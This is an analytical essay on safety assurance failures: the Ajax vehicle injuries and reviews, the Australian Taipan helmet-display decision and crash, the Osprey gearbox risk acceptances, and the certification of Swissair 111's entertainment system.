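The Authority's audits found that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a safety case, especially when buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. Too often they produced a collection of safety evidence with no coherent argument linking it to the claim it was meant to support. The Authority thought the people who assembled these collections meant well, but acknowledged that the collections resembled the "warehouses" of impenetrable paper that Haddon-Cave had described.

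A store of accurate evidence can still hide a danger. Suppose a test report shows that a fire extinguisher puts out burning fuel in three seconds. Once someone files it under "fire", the file looks complete, even if one compartment has no extinguisher. A writer who has to argue that fire is under control in every compartment must state which extinguisher protects each one, and will notice that one is missing.

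The Authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and universities, which reported in October 2016. Niteworks advised the Authority to require an argument-based safety case in regulation, to make the sponsors of a new aircraft show early that the services could manage it safely, and to endorse projects at key milestones. The Authority accepted the advice. It had seen teams discover problems only once an aircraft was in service, and then have to restrict how crews used it.

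The Authority deserves credit for looking for these faults and publishing them, which nobody had done for the Nimrod. But it was evidently easier to change who owned the document than to teach people how to argue from evidence. Seven years after the Review, with a new regulator and named owners in place, many safety cases still had one of the main faults that Haddon-Cave had described.

### Ajax: injuries during trials

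The Military Aviation Authority has no power over army vehicles, and the largest recent failure of safety assurance in the British forces involved the Ajax, a family of tracked armoured vehicles built by General Dynamics. The Ministry of Defence lists six versions, including a scout with a 40 mm cannon, a troop carrier and a repair vehicle. The Ajax was to replace vehicles that the Army had planned to retire in 2014 but kept until 2023, so the programme was under pressure to deliver.

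The £5.5 billion contract was for 589 vehicles. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported that by December 2021 the MOD had paid £3.2 billion and received 26 of them, although General Dynamics had assembled and factory-tested 143.

Soldiers who tested the early vehicles reported harm from noise and vibration. The MOD offered hearing assessments to everyone it could identify who had worked on Ajax. Forty people declined, and the vast majority of the rest returned to duty, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by the UK Defence Journal. But Forces News' *Ajax* reported that the Army had medically discharged or downgraded some soldiers because of noise.

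Jeremy Quin, then the procurement minister, told Parliament in 2021 that an Army safety notice of December 2018 had restricted how crews drove Ajax because of vibration. The notice also stated that the design would eventually need an upgrade. It described the problem fairly accurately, unlike the entry for Nimrod's Hazard H73, but the Army relied on the driving restrictions and the trials continued.

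Ministry of Defence (MOD) procedure allows a project to pass a milestone with gaps in its safety information if it places limits, or "caveats", on use. The MOD's current *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) asks the responsible official to consider how a caveat will be communicated to the people affected and enforced, and whether several caveats together could create a new danger. It also warns against rushing these decisions to meet a milestone. A safety case report is due before user trials to show that the risks to participants are under control. These requirements are sensible, and the 2018 notice shows why the MOD needs them. A driving restriction protects soldiers only if it is strict enough and they can follow it while doing what the trial requires.

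### The reviews of 2021 and 2023

The MOD's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, commissioned a review of the noise and vibration from David King, the ministry's director of health and safety. King reported in December 2021 that serious failings had led people to work on a vehicle with the potential to harm them. He called the failure complex and systemic. The MOD did not treat safety as equal in importance to cost and time when it bought equipment. The Army did not believe it might be hurting people, particularly through vibration, because it tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such things.

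That expectation worked like an unwritten severity class. If everyone regards vibration as discomfort, they will treat a report of it as a complaint about comfort that needs no safety analysis. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when they regarded fuel leaks as normal. The Ajax injuries were harder to recognise than a fire, however, because damage from noise and vibration builds up gradually and no single event forces anyone to stop.

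The barrister Clive Sheldon then examined why bad news about Ajax had been passed on so slowly. His terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, covered how the department shared and escalated problems, but excluded whether the complaints about noise and vibration were accurate. He delivered his findings in May 2023 in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023). The problems were "systemic, cultural and institutional", according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*. People were reluctant to raise genuine problems, and senior officials were occasionally reluctant to listen. Sheldon found errors of judgement but no misconduct.

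The Ministry of Defence's *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review* promised improvements and expected regular updates from the programme's senior responsible owner to show ministers any problems early. A senior responsible owner is the one official accountable for a programme meeting its objectives and delivering its benefits. This made the person with the most to lose from a delay the main source of news that might cause one. An honest official can both run a programme and report its problems, but optimism about the programme will affect how they do each.

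### Declared ready in November 2025

On 5 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, announced that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the status the Army needed before it could send an Ajax squadron on operations. According to Pollard's *Ajax Vehicles* (2026), officials had advised ministers on the vehicle's safety and confirmed that it met all the criteria.

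The day before the announcement, Pollard had also taken the unusual step of seeking reassurance about safety from the senior responsible owner, the commander of the Field Army, the head of the Army and his deputy, and the National Armaments Director, as Felstead (2026) reports in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that he received the assurances in writing. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*, the phrase senior staff used was "demonstrably safe".

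On 22 November soldiers on Exercise Titan Storm, on Salisbury Plain, reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Pollard first put the number of soldiers at around 30, and later reports give 33 or 35. Nobody went to hospital. Commanders stopped the exercise at once, and Pollard paused all training with the vehicle.

Pollard argued, with some justification, that the quick halt showed an improved safety culture. On the earlier trials, people had kept working on a vehicle that could hurt them, whereas in 2025 soldiers spoke up and their commanders acted the same day. But this improvement was on the training area, while the written assurances had come from the top of the organisation.

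The five assurances Pollard received were more reliable than a single one only if the people who gave them had looked at different evidence. The same was true of the three endorsements of the Nimrod safety case.

### What the investigators found in 2026

A ministerial review reported in January. In a statement quoted by Forces News, Pollard told MPs that senior officials' submissions had not reflected the full breadth of the known risks, particularly vibration injury. So people inside the MOD knew about risks that the minister's papers left out or understated. Pollard removed the senior responsible owner. Markson (2026) reports in *‘Angry is an understatement’: Ajax SRO removed following ministerial review* that he also withdrew the vehicle's readiness status. In the Commons, however, Pollard said that he had "paused" it until the investigations finished.

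Army safety investigators found no single cause for the soldiers' symptoms, Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April. Noise and vibration had been below the legal exposure limits. The investigators blamed a combination of incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, poor air quality inside the vehicle, cold, and differences in training and experience.

This finding is more favourable to General Dynamics than the early headlines were, but it does not mean the soldiers imagined their symptoms. British law limits the daily dose of vibration, which depends on both the strength of the vibration and how long a person is exposed. For the whole body, the limit is an average of 1.15 metres per second squared over eight hours, and the dose rises with the square root of the exposure time. A seat that vibrates at twice that level reaches the limit in two hours. Whether a vehicle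 stays within the limit therefore depends on how long it is driven, the ground it crosses and its state of repair. The limit covers only vibration, and the soldiers were also cold and breathing bad air.

An assessor who checked each of these hazards separately could have passed them all, as one could have passed the Nimrod's valve and duct.

A panel of 51 specialists finished its work by July. It agreed with the Army's investigators that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it within the correct parameters, and it made 41 recommendations, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). Trials restarted, and the ministry resumed accepting vehicles from the factory.

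The panel's conclusion applies to vehicles with the right track tension and all their bolts, and some of the vehicles on Salisbury Plain did not meet those conditions. The Military Aviation Authority's standard top-level claim is that a system is safe to operate and that people operate it safely. The panel supported the first part for Ajax, but assuring a minister that soldiers can use the vehicle next week also requires support for the second, including evidence of how the Army actually maintains it.

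Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, published the last of the year's reviews on 30 November. He concluded that Ajax's quality was well short of what real operations would have required when the MOD declared it ready. He described a "plethora of design and build-quality issues" that made it unreliable and hard to operate, maintain and train on. Lynch (2026), in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, summarises the review as finding that soldiers had not been listened to.

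Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, according to *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), published by the defence news site Fox and Lion. He blamed optimism bias, poor communication, and failures of listening and assurance. The MOD accepted his findings, and Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, admitted that "we did not listen well enough".

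On the same day the MOD added £2.2 billion to the budget, taking the total above £8 billion. Pollard said most of this would pay for maintenance and support the ministry had always planned, though some reports described it as the cost of fixing Ajax. General Dynamics also called it a long-term contract for upkeep and upgrades. Part of the rest will pay for an automatic track tensioner, which should remove one of the faults found on the exercise. General Dynamics must also report to Pollard's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality.

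The company is responsible for building a vehicle that meets the contract, and Simcock's findings on build quality are hard to excuse. But the customer was a weak check on the company's work. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, had earlier found that the MOD, the Army, the procurement body and industry all contributed to the programme's troubles. They traced the troubles to more than fifteen years of abandoned armoured vehicle projects, through which both government and industry had lost their expertise. A government without its own experts has to rely on companies' claims about what they can deliver. The Nimrod project team had depended on BAE in much the same way.

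### What the comparison supports

The two cases can look like an experiment in which the MOD reformed aviation after Nimrod, left army vehicles alone, and got Ajax. Ministers seem to have drawn roughly this lesson. In April 2026 Pollard promised a new approach to Ajax, taken from aviation, that would link design, maintenance and operation. Separate named people in the Army will be responsible for operating the vehicle and for maintaining it, so that a commander's wish to use it cannot override safety.

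The evidence for that lesson is thin. No study isolates the effect of the aviation reforms. The MOD changed the regulator, the ownership of risk and the rules for safety cases within a few years, while retiring old aircraft such as the Nimrod. The accident record is also too short to show whether the reforms worked. If a disaster like the loss of XV230 would have happened once in 30 years on average without reform, there would still have been about a 60% chance of none in the next 15 years.

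Ajax is also a poor guide to how military aviation would have fared without the reforms. It was a new vehicle being brought into service, while the Nimrod had flown for decades. The Military Aviation Authority's audits found that safety cases were weakest while aircraft were being brought into service. The Army already had safety rules. Defence policy requires a safety case for any complex platform that could endanger life, and duty holders for land equipment as well as aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority did not oversee Army vehicles, but these two cases cannot show how much difference its oversight would have made.

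Simcock made a better comparison within the Ajax programme, where he found many of the shortcomings that Sheldon had reported in 2023, although every leader had changed in the meantime. He concluded that the culture and the system were to blame, not a few people's poor decisions. His finding is strong evidence that replacing the leaders was not enough, but weaker evidence that culture was the cause, because the contract, the manufacturer and the pressure to deliver a late vehicle had also stayed the same.

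Ajax also shows a difficulty with Haddon-Cave's remedy of naming an accountable person. The programme had a named senior responsible owner throughout, but that official was accountable for delivering it, whereas an aviation duty holder is accountable for the lives of the people who fly. The Army's new arrangement moves towards the aviation model. Its first real test will come when the person responsible for maintenance refuses to release a vehicle that a commander wants to use.

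## Known dangers accepted on paper in the Taipan and Osprey aircraft

Before one of its Taipan helicopters crashed in July 2023, the Australian Army approved an upgrade to the aircrew's helmet display that its own test pilots had rated, in a report, an unacceptable risk to flight safety. In the United States, the office that manages the V-22 Osprey knew for years about weaknesses in the aircraft's gearboxes and clutches while the armed services kept flying it. The Nimrod team had graded the risk of a fire that nobody had properly assessed, but with the Taipan and the Osprey, specialists had identified the danger and officials decided to carry on. This is risk acceptance, which can be a legitimate decision or a mere formality.

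### What the Taipan's test pilots found

The Taipan, or MRH-90, was the Australian version of the NH90, a European transport helicopter. Its pilots wore TopOwl, a helmet made by the French company Thales that projects flight data and a night-vision image onto the visor. This lets pilots read the aircraft's height, speed and attitude (its angle to the horizon) while looking outside. But Australian test pilots reported that the projection lost about half of the system's visual gain. The accident investigator Mark Ogden describes this and the dispute that followed in *Deadly MRH90 crash report part 2*.

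A software upgrade, version 5.10, changed the symbols on the visor. The Army Aviation Test and Evaluation Section, where the test pilots worked, found that the scale showing whether the nose is up or down had a problem when the pilot turned to look out of either side of the aircraft.

A helmet display that shows the aircraft's attitude is difficult to design because the horizon moves differently depending on where the pilot looks. When the pilot looks straight ahead, the horizon drops if the nose rises and tilts if the aircraft banks. When the pilot looks directly out of a side window, a raised nose makes the horizon tilt, and a bank makes it move up or down. Fixed instruments avoid this problem because they stay in front of the pilot, but a helmet display moves with the head. Its designers have to decide whether the symbols should follow the aircraft's nose or the pilot's view, and a pilot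 who assumes the wrong one will misread the attitude. The real horizon would expose the mistake on a clear day, but the pilot may not be able to see it at night, over water and in rain.

The test pilots rated the display upgrade "unacceptable" after two flights, both in daylight. The Army's Standards Section then wanted more testing. It could have sent the display back to the test pilots or to accredited testers in the Air Force or Navy, but it chose an operational evaluation, which rated the problem "undesirable" and recommended extra training. The test pilots read the evaluation and kept their original rating. The Army Aviation Branch approved the upgrade and the evaluation's recommendations.

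### Whether the second evaluation was a good reason to go ahead

The Army had some reason to doubt its test pilots. The Australian Navy had accepted the helmet and its software, and the German Army was using them. Captain Andrew Balaam, a Taipan pilot, told an official inquiry that the "unacceptable" result looked like "a bit of an outlier" because the upgrade had passed the manufacturer's tests, according to AAP's *Safety test found upgrade used in crash unacceptable*. The result was also based on only two flights.

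Showing that a display can mislead a pilot takes less evidence than showing how often it will. If a skilled test pilot misreads the aircraft's attitude once on a clear afternoon, that is enough to show the problem exists. To show that it is rare, evaluators need many flights in the conditions where it matters. By the statistical rule that applied to the Nimrod's service record, thirty night flights without a misreading would still be consistent with a rate of one in every ten flights. Approval by other operators is useful evidence only if they fly in similar conditions, and the Taipan's pilots flew low over the sea at night in close formation.

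Seeking another opinion is good practice when a test is small, but it becomes a problem if an organisation does so only after bad results. Suppose a display is unsafe, and each evaluation has a 30% chance of passing it by mistake. If the organisation stops at the first pass but orders another evaluation after a failure, the chance of approval rises to 51%. With a third attempt it reaches about 66%. These figures assume that the evaluations are independent. Nobody has shown that the Army ordered more evaluations to get a better answer, but whoever approves the equipment should still read every result and ask what the later evaluators learned that would justify setting aside the earlier finding.

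The Army had two ratings that disagreed and a procedure that could have settled which was right. The brief for the decision called for a full risk analysis, and for someone to track the problem and check that the controls were working. Investigators later found no documented hazard analysis or risk assessment, so the Army had no analysis explaining why the milder rating was right. According to Ogden, the Army also did not seek approval from the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, the military regulator.

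The main control left was training. For example, a pilot can learn to look forward before reading the attitude, but has to remember to do this when tired and busy. Training helps least when the pilot does not know that anything is wrong. If the Army had restored the old symbols or corrected the new ones, pilots would not have needed to remember this precaution.

### The crash of Bushman 83

On the night of 28 July 2023, four Taipans flew from Proserpine airport in Queensland to collect troops from Lindeman Island during Exercise Talisman Sabre. FlightGlobal reported that showers reduced visibility at times and that the formation held in a left-hand pattern, although the crews had been briefed for a right-hand one. The third helicopter, Bushman 83, descended rapidly and hit the sea. The crash killed all four men on board: Captain Danniel Lyon, Lieutenant Maxwell Nugent, Corporal Alexander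 Naggs and Warrant Officer Joseph Laycock.

The Defence Flight Safety Bureau, which investigates military air accidents, published its report in May 2025. The head of military aviation safety accepted all 46 recommendations, according to the Department of Defence's *Release aviation safety investigation report into Exercise Talisman Sabre 23 MRH-90 accident* (2025). The investigators concluded that the pilots had become disoriented without realising it. A pilot in that state corrects for an attitude the aircraft does not have, and these pilots were flying too low to have time to recover.

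The Defence Flight Safety Bureau's *Defence Aviation Safety Investigation*, a summary of the report, lists several conditions that made this more likely. The horizon was probably invisible at times while the pilots concentrated on holding their position. The cabin doors were shut to keep out the rain, so the two aircrewmen in the back could not see enough to help. People in important safety jobs often had more work than they could do. The full report also found that both pilots were fatigued and the captain was tired enough to be a safety risk.

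The investigators found no mechanical failure and thought it almost certain that the helmet display had worked correctly. They were equally sure that the nose-up, nose-down scale had not contributed, because pilots flying in formation look at the aircraft ahead and do not use the scale.

Ogden is not convinced. In its last seconds Bushman 83 was more than 100 feet above the helicopter it was following, so its pilot may have been looking down and to the right to find it. The testers had worried about that kind of head position, and Ogden argues that the investigators should have modelled what the visor would have shown. Nobody knows where the pilot was looking, so Ogden has only raised a possibility, but it is enough to make "almost certain" look too strong.

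The investigators also did not examine whether the display was an appropriate system to use, even though a display can work as designed and still confuse people. In April 2025 the bureau's head told the inquiry that this question "was not within the scope of the investigation".

### What the inquiry concluded in November 2026

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), the military's internal watchdog, had appointed a separate inquiry in October 2023. Margaret McMurdo, a former judge, led it with Geoff Harland, a retired air vice-marshal. It held nine rounds of public hearings, according to the IGADF. According to The Queenslander's *String of tragic flaws led to fatal helicopter crash* (2026), the inquiry's final report also named spatial disorientation as the primary cause, but said that poor visibility, fatigue and known equipment deficiencies had made it worse.

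This does not directly contradict the safety bureau, which had ruled out one feature of the display, because "known deficiencies" could also cover the weak night-vision image. But the inquiry treated shortcomings in the equipment as part of the explanation, while the bureau had put everything it said about the display under the heading of findings that did not contribute.

The inquiry also found that the test pilots' concern about the display was never investigated further, partly because of tension between them and the Army aviation chain of command. Taken literally, that finding is hard to reconcile with the operational evaluation, which did look at the problem again. But it fairly describes what happened after the evaluation, because the risk analysis that should have followed was missing.

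McMurdo found that safety came second to delivery, in an environment of "elevated but normalised risk". Army aviation had known about high rates of fatigue since 2016, and those rates were at a four-year high at the time of the crash. Nobody completed a risk assessment before the exercise. Captain Lyon, who commanded Bushman 83, had warned that administrative work was limiting how much he and other pilots could fly, and that this could lead to a death.

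His warning matters for the helmet display because the Army had accepted the upgrade on the understanding that training would deal with the problem, and one of its own pilots was now reporting that pilots were not flying enough. The safety bureau also reported that the captain had logged only 87 hours of instrument flying in at least six years on the Taipan, less than 15 hours a year. Whatever training the evaluators had in mind, the conditions behind the original decision were getting worse, and this should have been a reason to reopen it.

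Such changes were hard to notice in the Army's reporting system. Between 2021 and 2023, it had more than a thousand air safety reports open in every quarter, and about 130 new ones arrived each quarter. The backlog equalled almost two years of new reports.

The bureau found that the conditions behind the Taipan's elevated risk were "understood, documented, communicated and accepted" by the accountable manager, the senior officer responsible for the Army's flying. Such a signature can mean little, even though this is what risk acceptance should look like on paper. As Ogden points out, the investigators did not ask whether the officer was right to accept the risk or what the reasons were. A crew also could not use a general acceptance of elevated risk to decide whether to fly in formation through showers on a particular night.

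Australian Aviation's *Defence chief accepts recommendations from Taipan enquiry* (3 December 2026) reported that Admiral Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, had accepted almost all of the inquiry's recommendations. Defence has permanently retired the Taipan, so the changes can only protect the crews of other aircraft.

The first investigation is still disputed. Ian Wilson, a former Army test pilot, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that some of the investigation's findings contradicted the evidence or relied on fabricated evidence, according to The Nightly's *Taipan helicopter crash investigation ‘corrupted’, inquiry told*. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Innes, representing the Defence Aviation Authority, later told the committee that he knew of no cover-up "of any sort", as The Nightly's *Taipan helicopter crash inquiry* reported. Wilson's accusation goes much further than Ogden's complaint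 that investigators failed to ask some obvious questions. The McMurdo inquiry did find that the Defence Flight Safety Bureau was beholden to the chain of command and could not act independently, although the bureau says it has the authority to investigate independently of that chain.

### The Osprey's gearboxes and clutches

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. An engine at each wingtip drives the nearest rotor through a gearbox, which reduces the engine's speed to one the rotor can use. A shaft through the wing connects the two sides, so one engine can turn both rotors if the other fails. But if a gearbox breaks up, its rotor loses drive from both engines.

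Each engine also has a clutch, which lets the rotor keep turning if the engine stops. Occasionally a clutch slips for a moment and power crosses the wing from the other engine. When the clutch grips again, it sends a violent shock through the gears and shafts. The services call this a hard clutch engagement and have recorded cases since 2010. In June 2022 an Osprey crashed in California, killing five Marines, after a hard clutch engagement affected both sides of the aircraft. The Marine Corps investigation did not blame the crew.

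On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Yakushima in Japan, killing all eight people on board. A week later Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, stopped the Air Force's Ospreys from flying because early evidence pointed to a failure of the aircraft itself. The underlying cause was still unknown, according to the announcement reproduced in Soldier Systems' *AFSOC Commander Directs CV-22 Operational Standdown* (2023).

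Air Force investigators reported in August 2024 that a gear in the left gearbox had broken. Detectors had repeatedly warned the crew about metal chips in the gearbox oil, and the investigators held that the decision to continue the flight was also a cause. They also criticised the Osprey's programme office for not properly telling the services what its own safety assessments showed about the gearboxes. The crew might have landed sooner if they had known how quickly chips could lead to a broken gearbox.

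### Who may accept an American military risk

The V-22 Joint Program Office manages the Osprey for the Marine Corps, the Navy and the Air Force. When its engineers identify a hazard, they record its severity and probability, any temporary precautions and a proposed repair in a system safety risk assessment. Someone with enough authority must then accept the remaining risk.

The Pentagon's standard method, MIL-STD-882E, grades each risk by severity and probability, and Pentagon policy sets how senior an official must be to accept each grade. If a hazard could kill people or destroy the aircraft, and engineers expect it to happen at some point in an aircraft's life, the risk is "high" and only the service's head of acquisition can accept it. If they think such a hazard is unlikely but possible, the risk is "serious" and the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept it. If they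 think it so unlikely that it may never happen, the risk is "medium" and the programme's own manager can accept it. Representatives of the aircraft's users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

Sending the worst risks to the most senior people makes sense, but it means the estimate of probability determines whether the programme needs anyone else's permission. A manager who is short of money and aircraft has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and for a rare mechanical failure there may be too little data to prove it wrong. The Nimrod team's rating of a fire as "improbable" had a similar effect.

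### How a temporary acceptance becomes permanent

Naval Air Systems Command and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, each published a review of the Osprey in December 2025. Both found that serious known risks had gone unresolved for years. The programme had recorded and assessed these risks but had been slow to remove them.

This can happen without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak gear will destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 20 years on average. An official who accepts the risk for a year, while engineers design a better gear, takes about a 5% chance of a crash. That may be reasonable if the alternative is to ground every aircraft. But if the official's successors renew the decision nine times, the chance of a crash over the ten years is about 40%, although none of them accepted more than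 5%. Renewing the decision also costs much less each year than a new gearbox. To see the problem, an official would need to know how long the risk had been open and how long the repair would take, and judge the total risk over that whole period.

The services added precautions after the Japan crash. When Ospreys returned to flight in March 2024, crews had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable landing site. This limit is a real control and is easier to check than a promise of training, but it depends on a failing gearbox giving at least 30 minutes' warning and on the crew heading for the site as soon as the warning appears. In December 2024 the services paused Osprey flights again after a near-crash in New Mexico raised new concerns about the metal in the gearboxes.

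The lasting fixes are a redesigned clutch assembly and gearboxes with gears made from more thoroughly refined steel, which should contain fewer of the impurities that start cracks. Replacing these parts across the fleet takes years, so crews will keep flying with the older ones and officials will have to keep accepting the risk.

### How the two cases differ

The Australian dispute was about how dangerous the display was. The people best qualified to judge had given a clear answer, but the Army preferred a milder one without working out why the two differed. At least in principle, it could have kept the old software until somebody settled the question.

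The Osprey left less room for disagreement. Nobody doubted that a broken gearbox could bring the aircraft down, and the services could not switch to an earlier, safer gearbox. They also had no other aircraft that could land like a helicopter and cruise as fast or as far. At first, this made accepting the risk easier to justify, but the justification weakened with each year that passed without a repair.

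The failures therefore call for different checks. A reviewer of the Taipan decision needed to compare the two evaluations and ask for the missing risk analysis. A reviewer of the Osprey needed the dates on all the assessments, because each one might have looked sound on its own.

### When accepting a known risk is legitimate

A known risk is easiest to defend when refusing it would also lead to deaths. For example, a commander might send a helicopter through bad weather to collect wounded soldiers. The crew may die, but the wounded will probably die if nobody goes, so the commander can defend the decision even if the helicopter crashes.

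An exercise differs from a rescue because its purpose is to prepare people, and a commander can usually postpone it or make it easier. Crews have to practise flying at night and in formation before they do it in a war, so some risk is justified. But the benefit of flying on one particular evening is small. A commander who accepts the same risk for an exercise as for a rescue probably has not weighed that risk against the benefit.

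The purpose of the flight is only part of the answer, because the danger may be poorly described even when there is a good reason to fly. The person who signs should see the most unfavourable finding in its original wording. The Taipan's display is harder to approve after reading "The test pilots consider this unacceptable and have not changed their minds" than after reading "a later evaluation recommended additional training", though both statements are true.

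The people who will be in the aircraft need the same information, because a crew cannot meaningfully accept a risk that only the programme office understands. They cannot always refuse to fly, but they can act on what they know, for instance by landing at the first sign of metal in the oil.

A safety case should also include evidence that its risk controls work in the conditions where crews will rely on them. For the helmet display, the Army could have gathered this evidence in a simulator, with tired pilots flying in formation over a dark sea and turning their heads to find the aircraft ahead. If the pilots had misread their own aircraft's attitude despite the extra training, the Army would have learned that this training, its main control, was inadequate before anyone flew with the display.

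Finally, an acceptance of a known danger should include the conditions that would end it. For the Osprey, that could have been a deadline for the programme to fit new gears or justify the whole delay to somebody more senior. For the Taipan, it could have been a minimum number of flying hours for each pilot. Captain Lyon's complaint about paperwork would then have been a report that pilots were about to fall below the minimum, and somebody would have had to decide whether they could keep using the display.

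## Two delegated approvals before the 737 MAX

The Australian Army approved the Taipan's helmet display after its test pilots had warned of the danger in writing. Delegated certification can fail earlier, when nobody making the findings recognises the danger. This happened in two American approvals before the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software made delegation a public controversy. In 1996 a private company certified an entertainment system for Swissair's MD-11 airliners without knowing the aircraft well enough to see that the system would undermine an emergency procedure. The people who reviewed the Boeing 787's batteries knew their aircraft much better, but they accepted an assumption based on a single test.

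### An entertainment system for Swissair

Interactive Flight Technologies, an Arizona company that specialised in networked gaming machines, offered to install its in-flight entertainment system in Swissair's aircraft for free in return for a share of the gambling revenue. SR Technics, which maintained the fleet, objected in 1994 that the system was underdeveloped and in 1995 that it was heavy and needed a lot of power. Swissair's marketing department persuaded management to reconsider, and the companies signed a letter of intent in May 1996. *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*, by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), traces this history.

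A major change to a certified aircraft needs its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate. Interactive Flight hired Hollingsead International to design and install the wiring, and Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify it. Santa Barbara was a "designated alteration station", a private company that could issue these certificates on behalf of the FAA, and it was working for the company whose design it had to judge.

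Santa Barbara also lacked the inside knowledge that can justify delegation, because it had no connection with McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-11. McDonnell Douglas supplied some data, but nobody asked it to review the design and no regulation required anyone to ask, according to the TSB's *Companies and agencies involved in the in-flight entertainment network project (IFEN)*. The Swiss regulator accepted the American certificate without checking the system.

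Under Hollingsead's agreement, Swissair was to define how the system connected to the aircraft's power. Swissair's specification did not cover this, and the TSB found no record that anyone had specifically asked the airline about it.

### Why the cabin switch left the system running

An airliner distributes electricity through "buses", shared supply lines that each feed a group of equipment. When an MD-11 crew could not tell where smoke was coming from, they used a CABIN BUS switch to cut power to the main cabin systems. If the smoke then stopped, the source was probably in one of those systems.

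In August 1996 Hollingsead's engineers drafted an analysis of the system's electrical load. They planned to power the system from the cabin buses, and they noted that crews shut these down in an emergency. They then realised that the cabin buses could not supply enough power for the whole system, so they moved four of its power supply units to AC Bus 2, which the cabin bus switch did not control. They did not consider how this would affect the emergency procedure. In a draft from January 1997, one section still showed the system on the cabin buses while another showed most of it on AC Bus 2. The version that Santa Barbara approved later that month did not mention the cabin buses, so a reviewer who saw only that version lacked the best clue to the problem.

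Swissair later cut the system back, and the aircraft that crashed had it in only 61 seats. Hollingsead did not revise the approved analysis for the smaller system. A revision would have been a good opportunity to check whether the cabin buses could now power it.

SR Technics had asked for a lockable on/off switch in the cabin. Interactive Flight wanted to control the system through software instead, and under its contract it lost money whenever passengers could not use the system. Santa Barbara worried in September 1996 that the missing switch might cause certification problems but documented no follow-up.

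Pilots could shut the system down by pulling a circuit breaker in the cockpit. This stopped the power supply units from feeding the screens and computers, but the units still received power from the aircraft through cables above the ceiling. The pilots had to pull four more breakers to cut that power.

The FAA described the danger in *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model MD-11 Series Airplanes* (1999). A crew that had used the CABIN BUS switch would expect all non-essential power in the cabin to be off. If the smoke continued, they might wrongly rule out the entertainment system and lose time looking elsewhere. A later step in the checklist would have cut the system's power.

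### What the FAA reviewed

Before Santa Barbara could issue a certificate, it had to send the FAA a letter describing the project. In the letter, Santa Barbara called the system "non-essential, non-required", and wrote that no failure of the system could prevent a safe landing and that the pilots' panels would not change. The letter referred in one place to a "telephone installation", probably because somebody had reused an earlier letter, and neither Santa Barbara nor the FAA noticed the mistake.

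The FAA asked for two additions, a flammability test and a "bowling ball" test of how a passenger's head might be injured by hitting the new seat-back trays. Both were sensible, but neither concerned the power supply. The FAA accepted the letter in October 1996. Hollingsead's later drawings put circuit breakers in the cockpit, which changed the scope of the project, but Santa Barbara did not tell the FAA.

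"Non-essential" describes what an aircraft loses if the equipment stops working. The term was accurate here, since an aircraft can land without films, but a live cable can start a fire whether or not the equipment it powers is essential. Much of the letter would have read the same if the system had been wired completely differently, so it was compliance-driven in the sense used for the Nimrod safety case.

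The certificate Santa Barbara issued on 19 November 1996 listed five documents, including the electrical load analysis, as "TBD" (to be determined). It covered only a partial installation that was not connected to the aircraft's power, so leaving those documents open was less reckless than it sounds. Santa Barbara had approved a load analysis by the time it certified a working system the following January.

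In an earlier audit, in March 1996, the FAA examined 19 of Santa Barbara's certificates and found at least one non-compliance or other issue in each, although its auditors considered none a particular threat to safety. One certificate lacked paperwork for a flight test of a telephone system. Santa Barbara replied that typical "non-essential" electronics did not affect the operation of the aircraft, and the FAA accepted its replies and closed the audit in May 1997, the TSB reported.

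Swissair 111 crashed off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998. Investigators asked the FAA whether the entertainment system was powered from a cabin bus. On 16 October, four FAA specialists and some Santa Barbara staff spent about four hours reviewing the certification file. They wrongly answered that it was, and concluded that the system complied with the rules. The FAA corrected the mistake three weeks later, according to the TSB. The reviewers knew exactly what to look for and still missed it, so a routine reader would have had little chance of finding the problem.

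A longer FAA review then found that the power switching was incompatible with the MD-11's emergency design, and in September 1999 the FAA banned the system. Other entertainment systems had similar problems. In March 2001 the FAA proposed adding a master power switch to one on some Boeing 737-300s and changing another on DC-10-30s.

### What the Canadian investigators concluded

The pilots of Swissair 111 noticed an unusual smell about 53 minutes after leaving New York for Geneva. They thought it came from the air conditioning and turned towards Halifax, but a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no smoke detectors. About 13 minutes after the first smell, they turned off the CABIN BUS switch, and 24 seconds later the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than eight minutes after they used the switch, killing all 229 people on board, according to the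 TSB's *In-flight fire leading to collision with water*.

The TSB concluded that the fire most likely started with an electrical arc, a spark that jumps from a damaged wire. Investigators recovered a piece of entertainment system cable that had arced in the area where the fire probably began. The TSB's formal findings, republished by the FAA (2022), call this arc "likely associated with the fire initiation event", but the TSB could not determine whether it came first. The TSB thought that at least one other wire was probably involved in the initial arcing, and that this wire could have belonged to either the entertainment system or the aircraft itself (*Swissair 111 Investigation Report*).

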